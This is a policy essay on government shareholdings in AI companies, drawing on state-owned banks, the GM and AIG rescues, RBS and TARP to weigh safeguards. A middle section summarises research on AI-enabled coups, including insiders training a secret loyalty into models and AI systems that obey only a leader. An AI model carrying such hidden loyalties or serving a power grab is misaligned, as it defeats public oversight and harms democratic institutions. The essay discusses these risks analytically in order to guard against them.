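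Many companies borrowed from both kinds of bank, so Sapienza could compare the interest rates the two charged the same company in the same year. If a company borrowed only from state-owned banks, she matched it with one of similar size in the same industry and region, with an identical credit score. State-owned banks charged about 0.44 percentage points less on average, or €4,400 a year on a €1 million loan.

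Italy's state-owned banks gave a larger discount to companies in the poorer south, which a government might have good reason to help. But they also favoured large companies, which are less likely to need help. Sapienza then identified the political affiliation of the chairpersons at 36 state-owned banks and found that a bank charged less where its chairperson's party was stronger, even after she allowed for lasting differences between banks and between borrowers. Political patronage explains this pattern far better than regional policy would.

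*Politicians and banks* (Dinc, 2005) compared government-owned and private banks in 36 countries from 1994 to 2000. In emerging markets, government-owned banks increased their lending in election years relative to private banks by about 11 percent of their loans, or roughly $900 million at a government-owned bank of average size.

Dinc found no such effect in developed economies, but this is only limited reassurance for the United States. His estimate for those countries is slightly below zero, but the margin of error includes an increase of about 4 percent of a bank's assets, compared with an estimate of 5.5 percent in emerging markets. Politicians can also do favours without increasing total lending. Sapienza found political influence on loan interest rates in Italy, one of Dinc's developed economies.

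La Porta, Lopez-De-Silanes and Shleifer (2002), in *Government Ownership of Banks*, found that countries with more state ownership of banks later had slower growth in income and productivity. These countries also tended to have inefficient governments and weak property rights, so state ownership may not have caused the slower growth.

None of this research shows what would happen with a 5 percent stake. Dinc counted a bank as government-owned only if the state controlled at least 20 percent, and in Italy, politicians chose the banks' senior managers. The results are more relevant to the 50 percent voting stake that Sanders proposes.

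### General Motors and Congress

General Motors (GM) is the best-known recent American example of political pressure on a state-owned company. In June 2009, when the government was about to take a 60 percent stake, President Obama promised that GM would decide for itself where to open plants and which cars to build. But members of Congress were already lobbying the company and the White House on such decisions (KPBS, 2009).

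Much of the lobbying was about dealers. A bankruptcy court had allowed GM and Chrysler to end about 2,000 dealers' contracts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Motor Vehicle Industry Restructuring and Dealership Terminations*. Senator Amy Klobuchar persuaded GM to spare a large dealership in Minnesota. Representative Gabrielle Giffords did the same for a Cadillac dealer in Tucson with 80 employees, and said she had only helped GM to "focus on his case". State ownership had given lawmakers a respectable reason to interfere. The Truth About Cars' *Government Motors Revealed* (2009) quotes a press report in which lawmakers said they had a duty to guard the public's investment.

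GM also planned to close a parts distribution centre in the Massachusetts district of Barney Frank, who chaired the House committee overseeing the rescue money. LAist reports that Frank e-mailed the White House and telephoned GM to object. GM kept the centre open. HeraldNet's *GM, Chrysler car dealer cuts ‘quite painful’* reports that a Republican congressman challenged GM's chief executive about this decision at a hearing.

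The White House, which controlled the government's shares, opposed a bill to restore the dealers' contracts and warned of a "dangerous precedent", The Washington Times (2009) reported. The bill had 284 co-sponsors, almost two-thirds of the House. GM and Chrysler then agreed to review the closures, apparently to stop the bill, according to The Daily Signal, a conservative outlet.

Chrysler gave way too, although the Italian carmaker Fiat controlled it. Both companies depended on public money and Congress could pass laws against either, which probably mattered more than the Treasury's votes at GM. The government's intervention at U.S. Steel's Granite City plant is clearer evidence of the power of ownership, because officials threatened to use a right that came with the government's golden share.

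A state shareholder does not always protect jobs. Sebastian Mallaby, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, estimates on its podcast *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* that Intel has cut about 15 percent of its workforce since the government took its stake.

### From car dealers to AI models

Officials might want an AI firm to build a data centre in a battleground state, give a contract to an ally's company or put a friend in charge. Usha Haley, a business professor at Wichita State University, told S&P Global (2025) that she expected political pressure on Intel to put factories in battleground states.

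Officials might also want to change the AI model. Developers train their models to refuse certain requests and to handle political subjects in certain ways. A government could press a firm to remove a refusal that hinders surveillance, or to make its model describe the government's record more favorably. A small change to a popular model would affect millions of conversations.

Dinc suggests that politicians can misuse a bank more easily than other state-owned companies because outsiders cannot easily tell whether a loan was politically motivated, its cost may not appear for years, and banks deal with every part of the economy. An AI firm is more like a bank than a carmaker because outsiders seldom know why a model gives a particular answer, and people in almost every industry use it.

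Anyone can put the same question to several firms' models and compare the answers, so users would soon notice crude propaganda in a public product and could switch to a rival. A special version for the police or the army would be much harder to check, because few people outside the government could test it.

### Customers, rivals and rescue

A government that owns shares in a firm gains when the firm beats its competitors, but it loses money if it pays for that success itself. If the state owns 5 percent of the firm and an agency overpays the firm by $1 billion, the state's shares gain at most about $50 million, so taxpayers lose at least about $950 million. The government does better when officials persuade a private company to buy from the firm instead of its current supplier, because the state's shares rise and that company bears the cost.

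Officials seem to have tried this with Intel. On the podcast, Mallaby cites a New York Times report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called technology executives, including Elon Musk and Apple's Tim Cook, and urged them to consider Intel when they needed chips. Ann Skeet, an ethics specialist at Santa Clara University, warned in S&P Global that officials could also let companies sell in restricted markets such as China only if they used Intel's chips or factories.

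Some analysts suspected that Nvidia had invested in Intel to please the administration. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that officials "had no involvement in this partnership at all", according to the Kent Clark Center's *Government as Owner*, a commentary on a survey of economists. His denial is hard to test, because a company might invest to please officials without being asked.

Mallaby thinks OpenAI offered the government 5 percent for similar reasons. In his view, the company is in financial difficulty and wants investors to believe the state will bring it contracts. His co-host, Rebecca Patterson, pointed out that OpenAI has plenty of access to capital. Both can be partly right, since even a firm that can raise money would like better terms.

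Investors who expect the state to rescue a firm will also lend to it at lower interest rates. If this expectation cut the rate on $40 billion of debt by half a percentage point, the firm would save $200 million a year that a rival with the same debt would still have to pay. The firm might take more risks too, as banks did in their lending after the Treasury approved them for public money in 2008.

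Share prices do not suggest that investors expect much lasting help from the government. In September 2026, the Swedish business paper Realtid reported a Yahoo Finance analysis which found that 14 of the government's 17 listed holdings were trading below their price on the day after each company's deal. USA Rare Earth's shares rose more than 80 percent in five trading days around its announcement, then lost the whole gain within weeks. But many of these companies are untested mining businesses, and investors might have more faith in the government's commitment to a leading AI firm.

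The case for rescuing an AI firm also depends on how many comparable firms there are. The United States has several leading AI developers, and Mallaby thinks losing OpenAI would probably not matter much. A government that owned 5 percent of one of these developers could let it fail and rely on the others.

If OpenAI's main rivals also gave shares to the public, the government would have less reason to favour one of them, but it would have a financial interest in protecting all the established firms from newcomers. Three Democratic lawmakers, quoted by the Cato Institute, have raised a similar concern about existing stakes, warning that the government may hold back competition and new technology by favouring the companies it owns.

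### What finance economists expect

In September 2025, a month after the Intel deal, the Kent Clark Center at the University of Chicago asked finance economists whether US government stakes in companies are "measurably detrimental to corporate performance" and whether they are "substantially detrimental to good corporate governance".

| | Harms performance | Harms governance |
|---|---|---|
| Agree, counting each economist equally | 46 percent | Nearly 60 percent |
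| Agree, weighted by confidence | 67 percent | 82 percent |

The Cato Institute, which opposes state shareholding, published the unweighted figures. The Kent Clark Center lists 39 economists, seven of whom did not answer. The unweighted percentages match 18 and 23 of all 39, so they probably understate agreement among those who replied. Very few disagreed with either statement.

Many of the economists thought the answer depended on the kind of stake. Jonathan Parker of MIT said that small non-voting holdings, like the Treasury's in 2008, do not measurably weaken governance. Stefan Nagel of the University of Chicago doubted that even passive ownership would prevent political interference. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh of Columbia said that fully state-owned companies perform worse, but that the gap narrows under partial ownership, for which there is "little hard evidence".

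Amit Seru of Stanford pointed out that governments may bend regulations to help companies they partly own, which could offset the effects of poor governance. If he is right, a company's good results may come from capture, so Intel's share price cannot show whether the government's stake is harmless.

### Access to the most capable systems

A government that misused advanced AI might be impossible to vote out, which would be worse than the money wasted through political lending and protected dealers. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could let a very small group seize power, even in an established democracy.

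They argue that such a group needs other people's help. A president who wants to ignore an election result needs soldiers to obey, officials to carry out orders and technicians to keep services running. If enough of them refuse, the attempt fails. AI systems that could do their work would remove much of this protection.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways capture could happen. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only the leader. Someone inside an AI project could give its models a secret loyalty, which might go unnoticed as the armed forces and government departments adopted the models. Or a few people could have sole access to systems far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion, hacking or designing weapons. Those responsible could be company executives as well as politicians.

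The danger of an AI-enabled coup depends on how far ahead one group gets in AI. If several firms have models of similar ability, a president's opponents can use them to uncover a plot or defend computer networks. AI would also have to control enough weapons, or persuade enough of the people who do, before it could replace an army. The probability of such a coup is difficult to estimate because no one has yet attempted one.

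A 5 percent stake would by itself add little to the danger of capture. Ordinary shares do not entitle their holder to use a firm's unreleased models or to choose how it trains them. At Anthropic, where the founders and a separate trust have control, even a state with a much larger stake could not give orders.

A stake that came with influence over appointments would be more dangerous. Sanders has called for government representatives on AI companies' boards. Directors learn about new systems before the public does. They also help choose the chief executive, who decides which staff can use or change those systems. A president who controlled enough directors could put loyal people in these jobs without breaking into anything or issuing a public order.

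State shareholding could also make an improper bargain easier. The president could protect the firm from competitors and regulators in exchange for private access to its best systems. Regular meetings between a company and a large shareholder would arouse little suspicion.

### What officials can already do without shares

The US government influenced AI firms several times in 2026 without owning any of them. In June, its order on foreigners' access took Anthropic's two most advanced models off the market, and a request, as Hindustan Times describes it, was enough to delay the wider launch of OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

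In a third case, early in 2026, the Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department labelled the company a risk to the military supply chain. Anthropic kept both exclusions and challenged the government in court.

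In the dispute, officials could punish Anthropic by taking away its government business, but they could not replace the directors who had refused them, as a controlling shareholder could. Other federal powers have similar limits. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that the Defense Production Act, the main law the government might use to direct AI firms, mostly lets it have its own orders filled first.

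Ownership could also make government influence harder to challenge. The supply-chain label was a formal act of government, so Anthropic could ask a judge to review it. If the state is a large shareholder and its representative informally tells the chief executive that a safeguard is a mistake, there may be no decision to review and no record of the conversation.

But officials also informally pressure companies in which the state owns no shares. Trump demanded that Intel's chief executive resign two weeks before the government took its stake. According to CBS News, the White House played an "instrumental role" in Nvidia's decision to bring back Huang in November 2026. An official can also have a private financial interest in a firm in which the state owns no shares. CBS reports that Trump personally owns tens of millions of dollars of Nvidia stock. The White House says that outside institutions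 manage his investments independently and denies any conflict of interest.

How much a state stake would add to these existing powers depends on its form. The table compares four kinds of stake in a firm worth $1.25 trillion.

| Stake | State's loss if the firm's value falls 10 percent | Formal power added |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent without votes | $6.25 billion | None |
| 10 percent, normally voting as the board recommends | $12.5 billion | Little, except on matters the agreement exempts |
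| Golden share with no economic value | None | Vetoes over named decisions |
| 50 percent with full votes | $62.5 billion | Usually enough to choose the directors |

Nonvoting shares mainly give the government a financial reason to go easy on the firm. A golden share doesn't, but it could give officials control over decisions that matter to them. Sanders's proposal would do both, on a much larger scale than any existing US stake. Under the first three, the government would still need its other powers to make a firm build something it had refused to build.

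### Public ownership as a check on private power

Private owners can abuse power too. If AI can help a small group seize control of a country, the executives of a leading AI firm may be better placed to do so than the president. They see the systems first, decide who can use them and could try to train a secret loyalty into a model, which outsiders would find very hard to detect. A public director with access to the firm's records might notice something that a regulator would miss.

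Advocates of public shareholding also worry about wealth inequality. The richest 1 percent of Americans own nearly a third of the country's wealth, while the poorer half own about 2.5 percent, according to figures Mallaby gives on the podcast. If AI replaces many workers, more income will go to the people who own the machines. Joseph Blasi, who teaches corporate governance at Rutgers University, argues that the public should share in the returns because firms built AI with public data, research and infrastructure, Hindustan Times reports.

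The state could share these returns without acquiring control by holding nonvoting shares, or by taxing the profits, as Anthropic has suggested. Advocates who want the public to influence how firms develop AI need to explain why votes would work better than regulation. One possible reason is that a director can object before a firm acts, whereas a regulator often hears about a problem afterwards. Troubled banks performed better after the Treasury appointed directors to their boards, which provides some support, but those directors had a fairly narrow job.

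Belfield makes a more ambitious case for public involvement, proposing a partnership between the US government, its allies and private companies to train the most advanced models. He argues that it would be safer and harder to misuse than a project run by one government or a few large companies. He contrasts it with the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs with money that officials hid from Congress and even from the vice president.

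A partnership could not easily work that way, because allies would want to know what their money was paying for and companies would want clear terms before they joined. The project would have to share its model training schedules and safety test results. A president who wanted to use it against domestic opponents would have to hide the plan from several governments and companies, any of which could object or leave.

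This protection depends on the partners having an alternative to the project. Belfield expects the US government to consult the other partners but make the final decisions. If the project succeeded, he would bring the remaining private and national projects into it and might eventually reserve the best chips for it. An ally could still leave then, but it would lose access to the most advanced systems. The project would also need strict secrecy to keep out foreign spies, and Belfield acknowledges that secrecy can prevent useful debate.

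His proposal supports shared control more than state shareholding, because companies could join the partnership and profit from it without giving the government any shares. He thinks outright nationalisation is very unlikely, since buying the companies would cost trillions of dollars and seizing them would provoke legal and political opposition.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, are more worried about concentrating power in the state. They use their own judgement to rate a US national project, in which the government races to develop advanced AI and control it worldwide, against a continuation of light regulation.

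| Risk | National project | Light regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Humans lose control of AI | High | High |
| Terrorists or other malicious actors misuse it | Low | High |
| War between great powers | High | Medium |
| A harmful regime becomes permanent | High | Medium |

Barnett and Scher think a national project would make it easier to apply safeguards and keep dangerous systems away from terrorists, but would leave fewer people able to resist an authoritarian takeover. They favour neither option and want countries to build the means to halt dangerous AI development together.

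A 5 percent stake without votes would bring few of the benefits or dangers of a national project. It would not let the government impose safeguards or keep a model out of the wrong hands, or let a president command the firm. A controlling stake would bring much more of both. The government could use its votes to restrain a reckless chief executive, but a reckless president could also use them to remove a responsible one.

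## Which rules limit the power that comes with a state stake?

A government can give up some of a shareholder's powers in advance. It can hold shares without votes, let someone else cast the votes, commit to selling the shares, or separate the officials who manage them from those who regulate the firm. Governments tried most of these limits after the 2008 crisis, with mixed results.

### Restraining the state's votes

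Nonvoting shares are the simplest limit, and the bank stock that the Treasury bought in 2008 was nearly nonvoting. Officials without votes cannot choose a firm's directors, but they still gain when its value rises, so they have a reason to regulate it gently.

A state with voting shares can promise to vote them in the same proportions as everyone else. Suppose it owns 10 percent of a firm, and the other shareholders split 60 to 40 in favour of a merger. The state then casts 60 percent of its votes for the merger and 40 percent against, so the result stays at 60 to 40. Abstaining could make the merger harder to approve, because many mergers need a majority of all voting shares, not just of the votes cast. Supporters would then need almost 56 percent of the other shares.

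The US government must normally vote its Intel shares as the board recommends. A rule like this favours the existing directors, more so as the state's stake grows. The table shows how much of the private vote opponents would need to defeat the board if every shareholder voted.

| State's share of the votes | If the state votes in proportion | If the state votes with the board |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | More than 50 percent | More than 55.6 percent |
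| 30 percent | More than 50 percent | More than 71.4 percent |
| 50 percent | More than 50 percent | Impossible |

Requiring the government to vote with the board stops officials from replacing a chief executive at a shareholder meeting, but they can still call him directly. He has good reason to listen if they also control his company's grants, export licences or public contracts. The Washington Examiner's *Trump, activist investor in the White House* describes a hypothetical case in which officials pledge a federal investment to a large employer that announces a new plant just before an election. The voting rule would not prevent this, because shareholders would not vote on it.

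The rule can even make informal pressure more effective, because the state must follow the board's recommendation however the board arrived at it. If officials privately persuade Intel's directors to support a merger, the government must vote about 9 percent of the shares for it. The directors also have less to fear from private shareholders who object.

A rule against informal pressure would have to cover officials' contacts with partly state-owned firms. Congress could require officials to put any request to such a firm in writing and publish it after a few months. Courts and journalists could then examine the record, but a firm that feared reprisals would probably not report an official who ignored the rule.

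### The AIG trust

The rescue of the insurer American International Group (AIG) is a good test of giving the votes to outsiders. In September 2008 the Federal Reserve offered AIG a loan of up to $85 billion in return for about 77.9 percent of its voting equity. The shares went into a trust for the benefit of the Treasury. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York's *AIG Credit Facility Trust Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the trust was meant to avoid conflicts with the Fed's roles in bank supervision and monetary policy.

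Three trustees with long careers in business and finance controlled the shares. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York's *AIG Credit Facility Trust Agreement* (2009) set these limits:

- No trustee could work for the New York Fed, the Treasury or AIG, or have a parent, spouse or child who did.
- The trustees could not elect anyone to AIG's board who had been a director, officer or senior employee of the New York Fed or the Treasury within the past year.
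- They could not join the board themselves or manage the company from day to day.
- They had to vote all the shares together, deciding by majority if they could not agree.

These rules kept the New York Fed from voting the shares, but it still had a lot of influence over the trustees. It appointed them in consultation with the Treasury, which recommended one of the replacements. It could remove a trustee whom it reasonably judged untrustworthy or neglectful. The trustees also needed its approval to sell any shares, and the agreement specified how they had to vote on four changes to AIG's charter.

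The New York Fed also gave the trustees its "nonbinding views" on how to vote. It thought that helping AIG repay the government was consistent with maximising the value of the shares. That is often true, but lenders and shareholders can have different interests. A shareholder in a weak company may favour a risky investment because it gains if the investment does very well and may lose little if it does badly. A lender does not share in that gain, so an owner that is also a lender may make a company too cautious.

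The trust could not protect AIG from Congress. It received the shares in March 2009, and later that month the public learned that AIG was paying about $165 million in bonuses to the division that had caused much of its trouble. The House voted to tax such bonuses at 90 percent, but the bill never became law. That May, the first three trustees, Considine, Feldberg and Foshee, reminded a House committee that others were also trying to protect the taxpayers' investment.

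The arrangement lasted two years, until early 2011, when the government restructured the rescue and the Treasury took over the trust's shares. According to *Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP)* (Webel, 2011), this left the government with 92 percent of AIG's ordinary shares.

A similar trust could stop a president from choosing an AI firm's directors if the president could not choose or dismiss the trustees. It would help to give trustees fixed terms and let only a court remove them. But independent trustees can also make bad decisions, and voters would have little power to replace them.

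### Royal Bank of Scotland and the duty to sell

In 2008 the British Treasury set up a company, UK Financial Investments (UKFI), to manage its shares in rescued banks commercially and at arm's length from ministers. The largest holding was in Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS), where the government's stake peaked at about 84 percent.

An arm's-length company makes it harder for a minister to give a bank a direct order, because the order has to pass through a board with its own published duties. However, the Treasury owned UKFI, and politicians could bypass UKFI and speak to the bank directly. In January 2012 RBS's chief executive, Stephen Hester, gave up a share bonus worth almost £1 million after the opposition planned a vote against it in Parliament, so the government did not need to use its shares. Many people would welcome that outcome, but politicians could use the same pressure to demand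 a loan for a friend.

Ministers decided in 2015 to merge UKFI into a new Treasury-owned company, UK Government Investments. Its framework document states that the British government does not intend to be a permanent investor in commercial firms that "it does not have a policy reason to retain", and requires the company to plan an orderly sale that protects value for taxpayers.

The government sold its first RBS shares in August 2015 and its last in May 2025, after the bank was renamed NatWest. It recovered about £10 billion less than the £45.5 billion it had put in. For most of this time the shares were worth less than the government had paid, and ministers were reluctant to sell at a loss. They could justify waiting by citing a duty to protect value.

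A fixed deadline would prevent such delays, but buyers would know that the government had to sell and could offer less. Congress could instead require the government to sell part of its holding each year, which would spread this risk over several sales. A rising dividend, like the one on the Treasury's bank stock, sets no deadline but gives the firm a reason to buy out the government.

The phrase "policy reason to retain" would be a large loophole if the state held shares in an AI firm, because a government that regarded AI as vital to national security could always find such a reason. Germany called its purchase of 50Hertz shares temporary in 2018 but still held them in 2026.

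A time limit on buying shares does not ensure that the state will sell them. The Treasury's authority to make new purchases under TARP ended in October 2010. Webel reports that in March 2011 the government still owned 92 percent of AIG, 74 percent of the car lender Ally, 33.3 percent of General Motors and 9.2 percent of Chrysler.

### What the TARP inspector general could do

Congress relied heavily on public reporting to control TARP. The Treasury had to publish monthly reports on the programme and details of each transaction soon after it happened. The law also required cost estimates based on market interest rates, which are higher than the government's borrowing rates. This made the investments look more expensive because the estimates included some of the risk to taxpayers. Congress could also see how expected costs were changing, as the Congressional Budget Office's estimate of the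 total loss fell from $356 billion in March 2009 to $25 billion in November 2010.

A special inspector general, a congressional oversight panel and GAO also oversaw TARP. The inspector general sent Congress quarterly reports, and GAO conducted regular audits. Roytburg notes that the inspector general told Congress in 2009 that taxpayers were not learning what recipients did with the taxpayers' money. There were good accounts of what the government paid and received, but they did not show how the banks had used the money.

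An inspector general can expose a bad decision but usually cannot stop it. The TARP inspector general criticised regulators for letting large banks repay the Treasury too easily, but the report appeared in 2011, almost two years after the repayments of December 2009. A president may also dismiss inspectors general, as Trump did with more than a dozen in January 2025.

The stakes the US government has acquired since 2025 have no such oversight and no official list. Jonathan Hillman of the Council on Foreign Relations told The Wall Street Journal, in an article republished by Mint, that Washington's portfolio has "many dealmakers and no chief investment officer". Britain does better, because HM Treasury's *Financial Transaction Control Framework* provides for a report to Parliament and the public on the value, risk and performance of the government's financial assets. The National Audit Office's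 *Managing the government's financial investments* (2026) values the portfolio, which includes loans as well as shares, at £203 billion as of March 2024.

Public reporting would matter especially at an AI firm without listed shares. Intel has to tell its investors about an agreement with the government, but Roytburg found no securities filings for the stakes in private companies such as Vulcan Elements. If OpenAI gave the government shares before listing on the stock market, the public might see the terms only if the law required disclosure.

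### Separating the owner from the regulator

None of these limits prevents a government from weakening a safety rule to protect the value of its shares. Nat Purser of the advocacy group Public Knowledge raises this danger in NDTV's *State As AI Shareholder*. The usual answer is to have one body hold the shares and another regulate the company, with separate staff and neither able to instruct the other.

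The US Commerce Department is both a shareholder and a regulator. It holds the government's Intel shares, and in June 2026 it required Anthropic to obtain licences before giving foreigners access to its best models. If the department also held shares in OpenAI, it would be regulating a direct rival of a firm it partly owned. It could favour OpenAI by making Anthropic wait longer for its licences, without relaxing any rules.

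Moving the shares to another department would free the officials who issue licences from this conflict, but the president could still instruct both departments. An independent regulator with fixed terms would provide more protection. The AIG trust similarly kept the votes away from the New York Fed, although the trustees could still ask the Fed for information it had received as AIG's lender. A separation rule for AI would also have to cover information, because a safety regulator may learn about a dangerous model or a delayed launch before investors do.

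### A fund answerable to Congress

Several former officials in the Biden administration want to replace the scattered US stakes with a formal fund. Fortune (2024) reported that Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, and his deputy Daleep Singh were already designing one in 2024. The Cato Institute summarises their more recent proposals. In January 2026 Singh called for a strategic investment fund accountable to Congress. In July Sullivan proposed a federally chartered fund that would invest alongside private capital in strategic industries. Peter Harrell, another former Biden official, argued in August that a formal fund could address the problems with Trump's portfolio.

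Congress would have power over a US sovereign wealth fund because it would have to supply the money. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Sovereign Funds and American Investment Strategy* points out that the US government borrows to cover its ordinary spending, so it has no savings to invest. In 2025, Trump ordered officials to plan a fund, but according to the Cato Institute, he apparently dropped the idea when the White House realised that Congress would have to act and might impose limits.

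Congress would have less control over a state investment fund if the fund could keep its profits and reinvest them. In 2010 Congress stopped the Treasury from reusing repaid TARP money, and it could write the same rule into a new fund's charter. The fund's managers would then have to ask Congress for each new round of money, though they might choose safe or popular investments to make approval more likely.

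Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed fund would take a 50 percent stake in each large AI company and vote its shares. IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026) describes a congressional report warning that the bill could face constitutional challenges. Sanders's fund and Sullivan's would both need an act of Congress, but they would have very different purposes.

Congress has already started writing rules for a narrower kind of state shareholding. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill that would let a Pentagon office buy shares in suppliers of critical minerals, materials, chemicals and batteries. DeHaven (2026), in *Senate NDAA Would Give the Pentagon an Equity Portfolio*, describes its main limits:

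- The office could supply at most 40 percent of the equity invested in a company at the time.
- It could invest no more than $500 million in one company.
- The Pentagon could own no more than half of the company, and the office could not have board seats or other voting representation.
- After signing preliminary terms, the office would have to brief Congress and wait 15 business days, or 30 for investments of $50 million or more.

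The 40 percent limit is probably the most useful, because private investors would have to put up the other 60 percent. They would have little reason to join a deal that officials arranged as a political favour, unless they expected favours too.

However, the bill has few protections against personal favouritism. DeHaven notes that it does not seem to bar deals that benefit officials, the president's relatives or campaign allies. The committee reportedly rejected an amendment against investing in companies tied to the president, his family or his cabinet, according to Reason's *Trump Has Used Taxpayer Money To Purchase Stakes in Dozens of Companies* (2026).

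DeHaven opposes the whole approach, arguing that limits and reports make state ownership look responsible and so make it more permanent. A president who acts without clear authority risks lawsuits and a hostile Congress, but a formal fund would give every later president staff, money and legal permission. The Cato Institute's *President Trump's Equity Deals and the Senate Defense Bill* notes that the authority in the Senate bill would last until 2037, well beyond Trump's term.

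This objection has some historical support. Congress set up the Reconstruction Finance Corporation in 1932 to rescue banks, and Lawfare reports that by the mid-1930s it owned stakes in about half of the country's banks. The corporation did not issue its final report until 1957. The Development Finance Corporation, which Congress designed to invest in poorer countries, has also become a model for investments in American industry.

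But refusing to write rules has not kept the government from buying. The Cato Institute counted 41 companies in which the government had acquired or announced a stake, although 22 of those deals had only been announced. Some Democrats already want to keep the successful investments. If Congress cannot stop the purchases, rules with an early expiry date would probably be better than none. TARP shows that Congress can end a programme's power to buy, even though selling the shares takes longer.

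### Vetting rules that keep investors

The state needs fewer of these safeguards if private investors supply the capital. A House bill, as DeHaven describes it, would let the government buy shares under the Defense Production Act only if a company could not raise private equity on commercially reasonable terms. It would also keep the government's holding below 15 percent and require the government to sell its shares when commercially feasible. However, an overly strict vetting law could itself satisfy the first condition by driving private investors away. Congress could address this by requiring officials to check, before buying shares, whether easier vetting would attract private capital.

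Lawmakers could exempt passive investors from further checks, meaning those who accept no board seat, no say over management and no access to unreleased technology. At Alder, the hypothetical bank that needed $50 million, a fund that stopped at 9.9 percent of the votes left a gap of $39 million. If passive investors could hold up to 24.9 percent under the exemption, the same fund could invest about $33 million and reduce the gap to $17 million. But several supposedly passive funds could coordinate, or a fund could influence the firm through a large supply contract, so an exemption needs rules on joint action and business ties.

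An exemption also needs clear wording. American Banker's *High Time to Revisit Bank Control Rules* complains that the three federal bank regulators interpret control differently and that many of their rules are unwritten. It says regulators have applied an exemption for mutual funds unevenly, which has kept a significant amount of capital out of banks. Lawyers who advise investors wrote the article, so it may exaggerate the amount, but a fund can hardly rely on an exemption it cannot interpret.

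Fixed deadlines reduce the cost of waiting. At its third-quarter rate of loss, OpenAI would lose about $7 billion during a 60-day review and roughly $65 billion during one as long as the U.S. Steel review. But an authority can easily get around a deadline if it can persuade the buyer to withdraw and apply again. Companies refiled 51 CFIUS notices in 2025. A stricter law could automatically allow a purchase once time ran out, although cautious officials might then refuse any buyer they had not finished checking.

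Repeat investors such as SoftBank could get approval in advance. The authority would examine each one thoroughly every few years and then need only a short notice before a new purchase. CFIUS already exempts some investors from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK from its review of minority holdings. An approved fund could change hands or take money from a hostile government between examinations, so the law would have to require prompt notice of such changes and let the authority suspend the approval.

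In a crisis, the authority could let an investor buy at once but suspend its votes until the checks were complete. The firm would receive the money immediately, and an unsuitable buyer would never gain control. If the buyer failed the checks, though, it would have to sell in a bad market, and some investors would refuse to take that risk. Firms and officials could disagree about what counts as a crisis, so the law should define the term in advance.

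Crisis rules also tend to last. In 2009 the FDIC set tougher conditions for private investors in failed banks and promised to review their effect within six months. Years later, lawyers writing in American Banker found no sign of a published review. Relief from vetting could likewise outlast its purpose unless the law set an end date.

These rules address a lack of private capital, but they would not prevent a repeat of the U.S. Steel case, in which officials obtained a golden share in return for approving a willing investor. Congress could bar a vetting authority from accepting shares, warrants or a golden share in exchange for approval. Officials might still obtain similar vetoes by contract, so the law would also have to limit conditions to those that address the specific risk the buyer created.

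### Should the state pass the same ownership test?

A law could make a government disclose its plans for a firm, as a private buyer of a US bank must, and say who will cast its votes. Those people could also face checks on their competence, integrity and financial interests.

Some of the bank rules would be harmful if lawmakers applied them to the state. A company that controls a US bank must support the bank if it gets into trouble. If a government that controlled an AI firm had the same duty, the law would guarantee a rescue that investors could otherwise only hope for, and the firm could borrow more cheaply than its rivals. A rule against owning other businesses would also make little sense, since the government may already own shares in dozens of them.

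The authority that applies the test must be able to refuse. An agency whose head the president can dismiss is unlikely to reject the president's own purchase. With the AIG trust, officials who did not answer to the president had a role in vetting a federal stake. The trustees had to sign the standard application for control of an American insurer, which goes to state insurance regulators.

Britain was then a member of the European Union, so it needed the European Commission's approval for its aid to RBS. The Commission approved the aid in 2009 on the condition that RBS sell its insurance business and more than 300 branches. The Commission was protecting competition, not preventing political interference. RBS never completed the branch sale, and in 2017 the Commission accepted a package of support for rival banks instead.

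No similar authority stands above the US government. Courts can rule on whether a purchase is legal, but the case over Intel's shares shows that a ruling may come long after the deal, if it comes at all. Congress seems the most realistic check on a large stake in an AI firm. It could require its own vote before the purchase, whereas the Senate bill requires only a briefing and a waiting period. Such a vote would do less to restrain a president whose party controlled both chambers. Members might also demand favours for their districts, as they did at General Motors.

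### Matching safeguards to the dangers

Even a government that passed such a test could misuse a firm's technology. Rules on votes and sales do not control who can use an unreleased model. A law could bar the state from using its shareholding to gain access and require a written contract for any government use. Independent reviewers with security clearance could then inspect the firm's access records and test special versions made for the police or the armed forces.

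| Danger | Most useful safeguards | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Officials weaken a safety rule to protect the shares | Independent regulator; separate body to hold the shares | Politicians press the regulator to protect payments to citizens |
| Officials interfere in decisions about jobs, plants or management | Nonvoting shares or an independent trust; published contacts | Threats involving contracts, licences or new laws |
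| Officials steer business to the firm or block its rivals | Open bidding; no role for the shareholding body in public contracts | Private calls to potential customers |
| Investors expect a rescue | Small stake; legal limit on further purchases | Congress removes the limit in a crisis |
| Officials change a model or gain secret access to it | No access through shares; independent checks of records and special versions | Secret cooperation by loyal executives |
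| Officials keep the stake for the power it brings | Gradual sales required by law; early expiry of the authority to buy | Congress extends the deadlines |
| A vetting authority demands shares for its approval | Ban on equity as a condition of approval | Contractual promises with a similar effect |
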